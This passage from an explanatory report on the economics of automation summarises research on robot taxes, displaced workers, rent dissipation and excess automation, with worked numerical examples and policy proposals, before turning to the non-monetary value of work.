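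| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local labour markets, 1990–2007 | Residents of places with many robots | About three jobs per robot, and lower wages | No overall loss in 2004–2016, according to Altindag and colleagues |
| Dauth and colleagues | German counties, 1994–2014 | Young people who would have entered factories, and workers forced to leave their plant | Two factory jobs per robot, offset by service jobs | Twenty years |
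| Autor and colleagues | US places facing Chinese imports, 2000–2019 | Existing factory workers, especially the low paid | About 1 point less likely to be working by 2010 | Mostly back in work by 2019, but often in lower-paying industries |
| Davis and von Wachter | US mass layoffs | Men who lost their jobs | 1.4 to 2.8 years' pay | Total over 20 years |

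## Can it be efficient to slow automation while workers find new jobs?

Displaced workers lose much less when they can move to other work gradually, as many German factory workers did, than when hundreds of them look for jobs at once. One response would be to slow automation until the workers have found other jobs. Economists have usually rejected this because the country would produce less than it could. Since 2017, however, several have worked out when a government should slow automation slightly, and two of them argue that it should do so even if reducing inequality isn't one of its goals.

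### Why the usual advice is to leave machines untaxed

The usual advice rests on the **production efficiency** theorem, which the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. According to the theorem, a government should not tax robots or other things firms use in production, even if all its other taxes discourage people from working or buying.

For example, a tax that stopped the firm from buying the depot machine that costs 12 an hour would cost society 3 an hour. The government could avoid that loss and still help the picker by letting the firm buy the machine and giving the picker part of the saving.

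The theorem also holds for a government that can't compensate each person who loses, as long as it can tax or subsidise every good and every kind of labour at a separate rate. It could subsidise wages for picking without taxing or restricting the robots.

Real governments can't do either of these things very well. They seldom know who lost income to a machine, and they mostly tax people by income, regardless of occupation. If a government paid pickers a large subsidy, many people would find a way to call themselves pickers. Economists who favour slowing automation drop one of the theorem's assumptions for reasons like these.

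### A worker who can't borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that displaced workers take time to find a new occupation and can't borrow much against their future earnings in the meantime. They also assume that the government can't lend or give these workers enough to make up for this limited borrowing.

Suppose a picker earns 40,000 a year until the depot automates. For the first half of the future, the picker is looking for work and gets 16,000 a year. For the second half, the picker earns 32,000 a year in a new occupation. Ignoring interest, a picker who could borrow would spend 24,000 a year throughout, but one who can't has to live on 16,000 a year while looking for work.

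Beraja and Zorzi assume in their estimates that extra money is worth half as much to a person who has twice as much to spend. Under that assumption, 1,000 now is worth as much to this picker as 2,000 later. The firm can borrow and lend, so 1,000 is worth the same to it in either period.

The firm only just breaks even on the last machine it buys. Suppose this machine lowers the picker's income by 1,000 in the first period, because it reduces the demand for picking, and raises it by 1,000 in the second, because it makes the new occupation more productive. The picker's total income doesn't change, but the picker is as much worse off as if they had lost 1,000 in the second period alone. If a small tax stops the firm from buying this machine, the firm loses almost nothing and the picker gains.

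The picker's shortage of cash doesn't affect profits, so the firm ignores it. The firm's owners are unlikely to be short of cash, since the wealthiest tenth of American households hold close to 90 percent of company shares.

The best tax is small because each further machine it stops would have earned the firm a larger profit, and that lost profit soon outweighs the benefit to the picker.

The argument holds only if workers are both slow to move and unable to borrow. If the picker could move at once to a job paying 32,000, the picker would be permanently poorer but would have no reason to borrow, so the timing of income wouldn't matter. If the picker could borrow freely, 1,000 would be worth the same in both periods. In either case, a government might still want to help the picker for reasons of fairness, but slowing the machines wouldn't make the economy more efficient. The argument also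 stops applying once workers have moved.

Beraja and Zorzi think their argument fits robots, automated tills and driverless vehicles better than AI that works with language. These machines tend to displace people on low or middle incomes who have few savings, while language AI affects better-paid workers who can borrow more easily.

### How much slower?

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy from 1980 onwards, matching the widening wage gap between routine and other occupations. In the model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5 percent of what firms invest in automation, rises to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

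| Group | Change in well-being, as a share of lifetime spending | For someone who spends $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$400 a year |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% | −$95 a year |
| Later generations | −0.08% | −$40 a year |
| Overall | +0.20% | +$100 a year |

The overall figure uses weights that don't count a transfer from richer to poorer people as a gain, so it measures only efficiency. But the tax doesn't leave everyone better off. In a simpler version of the model, the government could avoid making anyone worse off only by also slowing the movement of displaced workers into other occupations, which would keep wages there from falling. Beraja and Zorzi left that policy out of their estimates because programmes that steer workers between jobs often have mixed results.

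Beraja and Zorzi's estimate of the gain from slowing automation fell from 4 percent in a 2022 draft to 0.20 percent in a February 2023 draft, and the published figure is about the same. That figure stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent when they change assumptions such as how much people save or how often they switch occupations. But the twentyfold drop between drafts suggests that the result depends heavily on how economists build the model.

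Beraja and Zorzi found that the gain from slowing automation would be larger if machines spread faster than they have since 1980. They simulated this by making the wage gap widen more quickly than it did. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives another reason to worry about speed. In its model, displaced workers need retraining but places are limited, so each newly displaced worker lengthens the queue for everyone else, and some people give up and live on benefits. With faster adoption, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent to 26 percent.

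These percentages come from a model, and nobody has observed them in a real labour market. They also depend on the number of training places staying fixed. If a government could add places cheaply, doing so would be better than delaying automation.

### A tax until today's routine workers retire

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) drop a different assumption of the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem. The government in their model wants to help people in routine jobs, but it has to tax everyone's income on the same schedule.

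Suppose a picker earns 800 a week by working 40 hours at 20 an hour. An engineer who earns 60 an hour could make the same amount in a little over 13 hours. If the government gives a generous top-up to anyone who earns 800 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to collect it, so the government has to keep the top-up small.

Robots replace pickers and make engineers more valuable. Suppose a tax on robots raises the picker's wage to 22 and lowers the engineer's to 58. The picker now earns 880 a week, and the engineer would have to work more than 15 hours to earn the same. The engineer has less reason to cut back to collect the top-up, so the government can make it larger. If robots changed all wages in the same proportion, a tax on them wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the engineer's wage relative to the picker's.

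In their working paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro estimated that the best tax on robots in the United States would be 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade, 0.6 percent in the one after, and then zero. They also estimated that the US tax system, after its 2017 reform, already taxed robots at an effective rate of about 1.8 percent.

The tax ends because young people can choose their occupation after they have seen what robots do. People already in routine jobs can't change occupation in the model, so helping them doesn't discourage anyone from learning other skills, but generous help for future routine workers would. In a similar model by other economists, where nobody chooses their skills and technology stands still, the best tax on equipment is permanent and rises over time. The conclusion that the tax should end therefore depends largely on the assumption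 that new workers can adapt, which is more plausible for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old.

A temporary tax also requires the government to keep its promise to end the tax. Every later decade will have some routine workers who are too old to retrain, and a government that considered only them would want to tax robots again. If young people expect that, fewer of them will learn other skills.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a different argument for a robot tax in 2017. He wanted it to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to make up.

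### A formula for the tax

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that the government has to tax everyone by the same income-tax schedule. They avoid modelling how robots and workers share tasks, and ask only how much robots change the distribution of wages. With a single tax rate and a single measure of how people respond to pay, their formula becomes

*t* = *τ* × (*W*/*R*) × *ε*/(1 + *ε*) × *η*.

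- *t* is the best tax on robots.
- *τ* is the rate of income tax on an extra unit of earnings.
- *W* is the country's total earnings and *R* its total spending on robots.
- *ε* is the percentage by which people work more when their pay rises by 1 percent.
- *η* is the percentage by which 1 percent more robots widens the gap between one wage level and the next.

When robots widen wage gaps, the government can adjust income tax to keep everybody as well off as before. People then work less, by *η* × *ε*/(1 + *ε*) percent, which reduces income tax revenue. The best robot tax equals the revenue lost for each extra unit spent on robots. It works like a pollution charge, except that the harm is lost revenue.

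Costinot and Werning took *η* from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American robots between 1990 and 2007, which gives about 0.005 on average. American workers earned 245 times what firms spent on robots, and *ε* was 0.5. If the income tax on extra earnings were 15 percent for everyone, the formula would give

0.15 × 245 × 0.5/1.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percent. Costinot and Werning did the calculation separately for each part of the wage distribution and got 3.8 to 6.4 percent. The published article has lower figures, from 1 to 3.7 percent, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, an article from MIT's news office.

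The estimate depends on wage evidence that ends in 2007. Altindag and colleagues found that the harm robots did to local employment faded after about 2010. If robots' effect on wage gaps also faded, the tax should be even smaller.

In a simplified version of the model, Costinot and Werning show that the best tax on robots falls as robots improve and spread, even though inequality keeps rising, because each additional robot then does less to widen the wage gaps. They also found that a much larger tax on machines, even above 100 percent, can be best if a government cares strongly about the poor but can't change a badly chosen income tax. The benefit is tiny compared with the benefit of changing the income tax. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

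### What a brake of this size would stop

| Paper | What the government can't do | Best tax on machines | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Lend or give displaced workers enough while they move | About 5%, rising to 6.5–7% | Roughly zero by year 25 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Tax routine workers by a separate schedule | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Until today's routine workers retire |
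| Costinot and Werning | Tax each kind of labour separately | 1–3.7% in the published article | No end date, but it falls as machines improve |

A 5 percent tax raises the cost of the machine from 12 an hour to 12.60, far below the wage of 20, so the firm still buys it. The same tax raises the cost of a 19.50 machine to about 20.48, which is above the wage, so the firm waits until the price falls. A tax this small delays only machines that save the firm very little, and these are often so-so automation.

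Job-preservation rules are usually far stricter than this. By the rough figures for Minneapolis, requiring a monitor doubles the cost of running a robotaxi, which is like a 100 percent tax. An outright ban is stricter still. None of the three papers supports either rule as a way to ease workers' transition.

The case for delay is even weaker for make-work, because each hour of delay costs society much more. An attendant in a push-button lift may be as short of cash as the picker while looking for work, but giving the attendant money would be much cheaper than keeping the lift staffed.

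### Would better insurance make the brake unnecessary?

In the two-period example, the government could give the picker an extra 8,000 a year in the first period and take back 8,000 a year in the second. The picker would then have 24,000 a year throughout, and efficiency would no longer be a reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi accept that this would be the best policy but doubt that governments can manage it, because officials would need to know who was displaced and when. If the government instead paid everybody and raised taxes later, the taxes could push other poor people into the same cash shortage.

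Their model already includes unemployment benefits that replace 40 percent of former pay and income taxes that take a larger share from higher earners. The 0.20 percent gain comes on top of these policies. In the 2022 draft, they reported that slowing automation brought important gains even with generous social insurance, but that draft also contained the 4 percent estimate, so this finding deserves less weight.

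Beraja and Zorzi also calculated the cost of using wage supplements to help displaced workers as much as the tax would. The average worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116, about 29 percent of average annual pay. The total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, about 40 times the long-run cost of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. If the government taxed other workers by the amount that slowing automation would cost them, it would still need about $923 billion. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that wage supplements alone could be an expensive way to provide the same help.

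That comparison mostly shows how small Trade Adjustment Assistance is. Workers in the model earn about $7 trillion a year in total, so $923 billion is about 13 percent of one year's earnings. At the model's 2 percent interest rate, paying interest on that sum forever would cost about $18 billion a year, or 0.27 percent of earnings. That is a lot of money, but a rich country could raise it. A supplement is also a transfer, so society loses only the harm done by the extra taxes and the cost of running the scheme.

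Better insurance for displaced workers would therefore remove part of the case for slowing automation, and in principle all of it. How much of the case remains depends on whether a government is better at finding these workers and paying them on time, or at taxing the right machines and ending the tax when it should.

### Which machines to tax

It is hard to tax the right machines. A warehouse robot that carries shelves is easy to recognise, but conveyor belts and well-designed trolleys also replace people who carry things. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Syed, Akarma and colleagues point out that a flat charge per robot is the same whether the robot replaces workers or makes their work safer and better paid. They propose a ledger that divides the value of every piece of work between people, software and machines, but this would need so much record-keeping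 that it mostly shows how hard the problem is.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want an automation tax for a different reason, the loss of customers' spending. They acknowledge that the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, but think purchasing records may make this easier as more firms buy AI.

A government could instead tax one recognisable type of machine, such as driverless taxis or automated tills. That is much simpler, and Beraja and Zorzi's argument fits such machines well. But firms could switch to a similar machine that isn't taxed, and the government would have to choose which workers to protect.

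The reason to tax machines may not extend to AI in general. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), AI lowers the pay of office and professional workers relative to manual workers, which narrows the usual gap. Under the same income-tax logic as before, a government should subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines. The advice reverses only when AI has pushed office pay down so far that office workers start to consider manual jobs.

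Firms might also respond to a tax by moving abroad. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax partly for fear of putting the European Union at a disadvantage, according to MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019). The risk is serious for factories. A Korean tax, for instance, would give Hyundai another reason to put its humanoid robots to work in Georgia first. The risk is much smaller for taxi rides, shop tills and parcel depots, which have to be near their customers.

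Slowing automation also leaves customers with less output. The losses of 0.19 and 0.08 percent in Beraja and Zorzi's model include this, but the model leaves out accidents. If driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, as the insurance industry's research suggests, slowing their adoption also means more injuries. The overall gain is only 0.20 percent, so it wouldn't take many injuries to cancel the benefit of slowing driverless taxis.

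### What governments have tried

Governments have hardly tried temporary taxes to slow automation. The policy people most often call a robot tax is South Korea's decision in 2018 to reduce, but not eliminate, the tax relief that firms got for investing in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cites an evaluation suggesting that the Korean policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

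South Korea's approach is close to what Beraja and Zorzi recommend. Many countries subsidise investment for other reasons, such as helping firms that struggle to borrow, and American tax law seems to favour automation over hiring. A government can therefore slow automation by temporarily reducing a subsidy. The government also doesn't need to write a new definition of a robot, since the tax office already decides which purchases qualify.

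Nevada introduced an excise tax on transport companies that use autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed a tax on shops that install automated tills.

In August 2026 Gates repeated his call for a tax on robots and also called for one on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies charge for. He argued that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). A bill from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, would tax tokens and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers that would draw on technology companies'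 profits (Roll Call 2026, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

Most of these plans aim to raise money, and few would slow the automation of manual work. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that lawmakers have proposed, enacted or could adopt, and 25 of the 34 fall on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products. A token tax would raise the cost of a chatbot that answers customers' questions, but it would barely affect the cost of a robot that carries shelves. The exceptions include taxes on robots and robotaxis, and a reform that would tax labour and capital equally. This reform comes closest to the economists' advice, because it would remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers without penalising firms that buy machines.

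## Do firms automate more than is good for the economy?

The taxes in the last section would slow automation only while displaced workers look for other jobs. Some economists think firms automate too much even in the long run, because automation can save a firm money without benefiting the country as a whole. This can happen when a worker earns far more than their next-best job would pay, when taxes make workers more expensive than machines, or when one firm's layoffs leave other firms with fewer customers.

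### When a machine replaces a good wage

Suppose a job pays 30 an hour, the worker's next-best job pays 20, and a machine would do the work for 25. The firm buys the machine and saves 5, but the worker loses 10, so society loses 5 overall.

Counting output gives the same answer. A firm hires until the last worker adds only as much as the wage, so an hour of work is worth about 30 in this job and about 20 in the other. Before the machine arrives, the worker produces 30. Afterwards, the worker produces 20 elsewhere and the machine produces 30 but uses up 25, so net output is 25.

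Firms tend to automate jobs that pay workers a rent, meaning more than their next-best job would, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in May 2026. Suppose two jobs are equally easy to automate and the machine costs 25 in either. A firm replaces the worker who earns 30 and keeps the one who earns 20. If the replaced worker's next-best job pays 20, the rent was 10. The firm gains 5 of that, and the other 5 is lost because the machine costs 5 more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this **rent dissipation**.

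If the worker offered to stay for 24, the firm would save 6 instead of 5, and the worker would lose 6 instead of 10. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that pay can't fall that far. A firm may pay extra so that workers have something to lose if they slack, or a national union contract or licensing rule may keep the wage up. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the waste disappears if workers and employers bargain efficiently over the number of jobs as well as pay. Pay isn't always rigid, either. Minnesota's iron miners took a pay cut when their mines were at risk of closing.

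### Rents and American wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. They based the estimates on how far robots, specialised software and other machinery had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries, and on which groups had done the routine work there. People in the middle and lower middle of the wage range lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

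If a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average wage fell by about 20 percent relative to the other's. To find out how much of that fall was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo first compared wage changes within each group. In their theory, the worst-paid members earn no rent, so their wages fall only because employers need less of the group's labour. The better-paid members lose their rent as well. The data fit this. For each 10 points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top they fell by about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because machines couldn't yet do those jobs.

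Their second method was to identify which jobs paid rents and test whether automation had moved people out of them. They used several signs of a rent:

- how much more the job paid in 1980 than other jobs paid similar people;
- how far people's pay fell when they lost such a job and found another;
- how seldom people quit.

The jobs lost to automation were estimated to pay between 19 and 44.5 percent more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35 percent.

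Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation explains 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. The 52 percent figure leaves out shareholders' gains and inequality within groups, which automation reduced among the workers it hit hardest.

By making production cheaper, automation should have raised American productivity by about 3 percent over the 36 years, but the lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that, leaving a gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu said in *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an article from MIT's news office. Productivity as a whole rose by about 30 percent, so nearly all of the growth came from other sources, such as new products and better tools.

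### How much depends on the size of the rent

The 60 to 90 percent figure depends almost entirely on the size of the rent and how much the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines do the work about 30 percent more cheaply than people. If the next-best job pays 20 an hour, the simple calculation gives a result very close to theirs.

| Rent, as a share of next-best pay | Wage | Cost of machine | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Share of saving cancelled |
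|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 16.80 | 7.20 | 4 | 3.20 | 56% |
| 35% | 27 | 18.90 | 8.10 | 7 | 1.10 | 86% |
| 50% | 30 | 21.00 | 9.00 | 10 | −1.00 | 111% |

Their full calculation, which also accounts for competition among workers for the remaining jobs, gives 60 percent for the first row and 90 percent for the second. In the third row, automation makes the country less productive.

The 30 percent saving comes from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also applied it to software and other machinery because they had no separate figures for those. A rent of 35 percent would cancel about 65 percent of the saving if the true saving were 40 percent, and more than all of it if the true saving were 20 percent.

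Rents are also hard to measure. People in a well-paid industry may simply be better at their jobs, in which case their high pay is not a rent. The second sign avoids this problem by comparing the same person's pay before and after losing a job, and it gives one of the lowest estimates, about 20 percent. Even that may be too high if part of the old wage was pay for skills useful only in the old job.

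High pay can also make up for unpleasant work. Someone who loses a dangerous job and its extra pay hasn't lost a rent, and society has good reason to automate such jobs first. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this with a 1977 survey of working conditions, which lowered the first method's estimate from 37 to 28 percent and hardly changed the others. The quit rates also suggest that the high pay reflects rents, because people tend to stay in jobs that pay a rent but not in jobs that pay extra for being unpleasant.

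A rent of about 20 percent therefore looks fairly well supported, and 35 percent less so. At 20 percent, automation since 1980 was still worth having, though the country lost more than half of what it could have gained. The 52 percent is also uncertain, because Chinese imports and weaker unions hurt many of the same workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for how many people in each group worked in manufacturing, which should remove some of that effect but probably not all.

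### Dockers, attendants and make-work

A machine makes society better off only if it costs less than the worker could earn elsewhere. West Coast dockers earned $62.44 an hour in 2021 and might have earned $34 elsewhere, so a machine would have to cost about 46 percent less than their wage. For a New Jersey petrol pump attendant who earns $16 and could earn $14 elsewhere, 13 percent less is enough. The rent argument is therefore a much better reason to hesitate over a robot crane than over a machine that replaces a minimum-wage worker.

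But dockers' unions bargain over crews and machines as well as pay, and bargaining of this kind can prevent the waste. Most of the car workers and clerks whose jobs disappeared in the 1980s had less say over machines.

Low-paid jobs can still carry high rents. By the rough figures used earlier, a South African pump attendant earns R8,200 a month for work that costs the country only R2,500, so a machine would have to be about 70 percent cheaper than the attendant for the replacement to benefit the economy.

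The argument gives no support to make-work, however well it pays, because nothing has to replace the worker.

### Taxes that make people dearer than machines

Taxes can lead firms to automate too much even where workers earn no rent. Suppose an employer pays 30 an hour for a worker who takes home 21 after tax, which is just enough to make the job worth taking. A machine would do the same work for 24, plus 0.30 in tax. The firm saves 5.70 by buying the machine. The worker is no worse off, but the government loses 8.70 in tax, so society loses 3 overall.

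If the worker moved straight to another job that paid 30, the government would still collect its 9 and the country would gain 6. So this argument works only if automation leaves fewer people in paid work.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, while the tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of machines faster.

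By their calculation, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Those rates would raise employment by 4 percent, but would raise well-being only as much as a 0.38 percent rise in consumption would. The gain is small because the extra workers give up free time that is worth nearly as much to them as the work is worth to everyone else.

If a government can't change those rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of about 10 percent, under which a firm would automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than that. This would stop so-so automation, which adds almost nothing to output. The firm would lose almost nothing by keeping the worker, and the government would keep the tax on the wage. Acemoglu and colleagues would leave alone machines that do a task far better than people, and might even subsidise them. By the rough figures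 for Minneapolis, a robotaxi without a monitor is 36 percent cheaper to run than a taxi, so this tax wouldn't stop it.

Acemoglu and colleagues' article appeared with a reply by the labour economist Lawrence Katz. He doubted that tax officials could tell which machines fall just above the line, and he raised other objections:

- **Foreign competition.** A machine that saves a firm only a little may still keep it in business. Katz cites research on France, where automation raised employment in industries that faced international competition but not in others.
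- **New markets.** Driverless lorries might look like so-so automation, since they would replace drivers at a modest saving. But they could also make it cheap to send fresh food long distances, which would create local delivery jobs.
- **Capital can leave.** If investors respond to higher taxes by moving their money abroad, the best tax on machines is lower than the 27 percent.
- **Weaker workers.** American workers have lost bargaining power, so their rents have probably shrunk, and with them part of the reason firms automate too much.

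The first objection is weak for local services such as taxis and shop tills. The last objection fits a tentative finding in Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work that the loss of rents was greatest early on and then faded, as they would expect if firms automated the best-paid jobs first.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes a simpler criticism. It argues that the case against self-checkout leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they leave the tills. That isn't quite fair, since displaced workers in the model do move to other tasks. But the model's answer depends on how many people stop working when wages fall, and economists disagree about that number.

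### When machines replace beginners

So-so automation can also lower output by discouraging people from learning a trade. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies careers in which people have to do a junior job before they can do a senior one.

Suppose a person can earn 20 in each half of their working life in a job that needs no experience, or 14 and then 30 in a skilled trade. The trade pays 44 in total and the other job 40. But people prefer money sooner. If money in the second half is worth 60 percent as much as money in the first, the two choices are equally good:

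- ordinary job: 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32;
- skilled trade: 14 + 0.6 × 30 = 32.

Now suppose a machine can do the junior work very slightly more cheaply than a person. Junior pay falls to 13. Cheaper junior work makes senior workers more valuable, so their pay rises to 31. The trade still pays 44 in total, but it is now worth only 13 + 0.6 × 31 = 31.6 to a beginner. The beginner takes the ordinary job instead and produces 40 over a lifetime rather than 44. If many people do the same, the country ends up with fewer experienced workers and lower output.

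Asriyan and colleagues show that no policy can prevent this without making somebody worse off. People who were already senior when the machine arrived gain from it. They get 31 instead of 30, and they had earned the old junior wage of 14 when they were young. A rule against the machine would take that gain away. The machine transfers income from later generations to an earlier one and makes the country poorer, but the lost output isn't waste in the economist's sense.

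The result reverses if the machine is much cheaper than a beginner, because the savings then outweigh the loss of skill. It also reverses if machines replace senior workers, since beginners' pay then rises. When Asriyan and colleagues fitted their model to the American economy and its robots, GDP still rose, but only slightly, because so many people left the labour force. Their data also fit the theory, since employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and the pay gap between young and old widened in industries where robots took mostly junior tasks.

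This is a good reason to be careful about automating apprentices' work, but a much weaker one for jobs with no clear next step. A picker may become a shift manager, but few employers promote petrol pump attendants to a more skilled version of the same work.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

People who lose their jobs spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms largely ignore this when they automate, because most of the lost spending would have gone to their rivals. The simple formula for how far a firm automates is α = *s*/*k*, where *s* is the saving on each task and *k* is the difficulty of automating. It leaves out lost spending. The fuller version adds ℓ, the spending that firms together lose for each displaced worker, and *N*, the number of firms.

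Each layoff costs the industry ℓ in sales. The firms share the customers equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only ℓ/*N*. It carries on automating until the extra cost of fitting a machine to the next task, *k*α, equals *s* − ℓ/*N*, which gives

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and choose

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1 and the machine costs 0.30, so *s* is 0.7. Suppose also that workers spend half of their pay on these firms' products, and that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Then ℓ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. With ten firms and a *k* of 1, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.35/10 = 0.665 of its tasks, while the best joint rate is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

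| | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Pay that workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | 66.5% | 0.012 | 47% |
| All firms decide together | 35% | 0.061 | 24.5% |

Competition eliminates four fifths of the profit the firms could have had, and workers lose nearly twice as much pay. No firm can avoid this by automating less. If one firm stopped at 35 percent while the other nine went on to 66.5 percent, it would lose sales because of their layoffs without the savings from automating further, and would end up 0.038 per task worse off than if nobody had automated. A firm with no rivals would choose to stop at 35 percent.

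Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the part of the loss that each firm ignores, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). Here that is 0.315 per task, which is more than the machine costs and far more than the 5 percent taxes that other economists have proposed. In their model, a basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't slow automation, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task.

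### Does the lost spending make the country poorer?

The gap between 66.5 and 35 percent depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. In the Dutch study of firms that automated, workers who left because of the automation lost about 18 percent of their pay a year, assuming they bore the whole loss. With that figure, ℓ falls to 0.09, and firms choose a rate of 69 percent when the best joint rate is 61 percent. If the new jobs paid as well as the old ones, there would be no gap, and if they paid better, firms would automate too little.

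Workers also spend much less than half of their pay on one industry. Pickers might spend 2 percent on parcel delivery, which would make the gap tiny. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but the money that firms and their customers save also spreads to other industries, as Bastiat pointed out.

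In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, if owners spend half of their profits on the same firms' products, each firm automates 63.6 percent instead of 66.5, so the argument still holds. Outside the model, money that owners save usually pays for somebody's investment, and the people who build the warehouse or the robot spend their wages too.

Falling prices are a bigger problem for the argument. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount whether or not it automates, so when spending drops, only the price changes. The firms lose money, but their customers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages and leave out this gain. They acknowledge that this measure understates what people gain when better AI raises output. The joint automation rate they treat as best is best partly because it keeps prices up, much as a cartel would.

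Automation still causes a loss in the example. If displaced workers can earn only 0.30 in other jobs and the machine also costs 0.30, society gains nothing from automating even the easiest task and loses on the harder ones. This is the rent argument again, because the loss comes from the gap between the wage of 1 and the 0.30 workers could earn elsewhere. A firm with no rivals would cause the same kind of loss.

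A central bank could also make up for much of the lost spending. It cuts interest rates when spending falls short, so more layoffs bring a bigger response, which works like a smaller ℓ. The model doesn't include a central bank. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that adding a fixed amount of spending would raise every firm's sales without changing how much it automates, but that result doesn't cover a response that grows with layoffs. The bank's response could fall short if interest rates were already close to zero, or if layoffs came much faster than it could react.

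Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms. They don't claim that this has happened, and they describe the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

The argument is more convincing for a small town than for a national industry. If the town's main employer replaces its workers with machines, local shops and cafés lose customers, but the employer loses almost no sales because it sells mostly to people elsewhere. The central bank can't do much about that, because it sets one interest rate for the whole country. In the depot example, for each hour of work that the machine took over, the picker lost 5 and the town's shops and budget lost 1. A charge of 1 an hour, paid to the town, would make the firm take the town's loss into account and still leave the firm a saving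 of 7.

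## Is a job worth keeping when its output is not?

The calculations so far include only what the worker earns and produces, but many people think work has value beyond that. A lift attendant in a push-button lift does nothing that passengers would pay for, but the job still provides somewhere to be each morning, people to talk to and an answer when a stranger asks what they do. If those things are worth enough, a job with no useful output could do more good than harm.

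### What a job gives besides pay

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) summarises the best-known account of these benefits, by the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. People take jobs for the money, but work also gives them a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Jahoda thought losing these five things caused most of the distress of unemployment. The psychologist David Fryer replied that losing the income did most of the harm. The evidence suggests that both matter.

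*What is Work For?* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. Let *M* be a person's pay and *N* the value of the interest, company and status that the job brings. Let *T* be what the state pays the person when out of work, and *N*₀ the interest, company and status that life outside work provides. In its simplest form, the person is equally happy with or without the job when

*M* + *N* = *T* + *N*₀.

Someone with a busy family and a church choir may have an *N*₀ as high as *N*, and would lose only money if the job ended, while someone who sees nobody outside work would lose much more.

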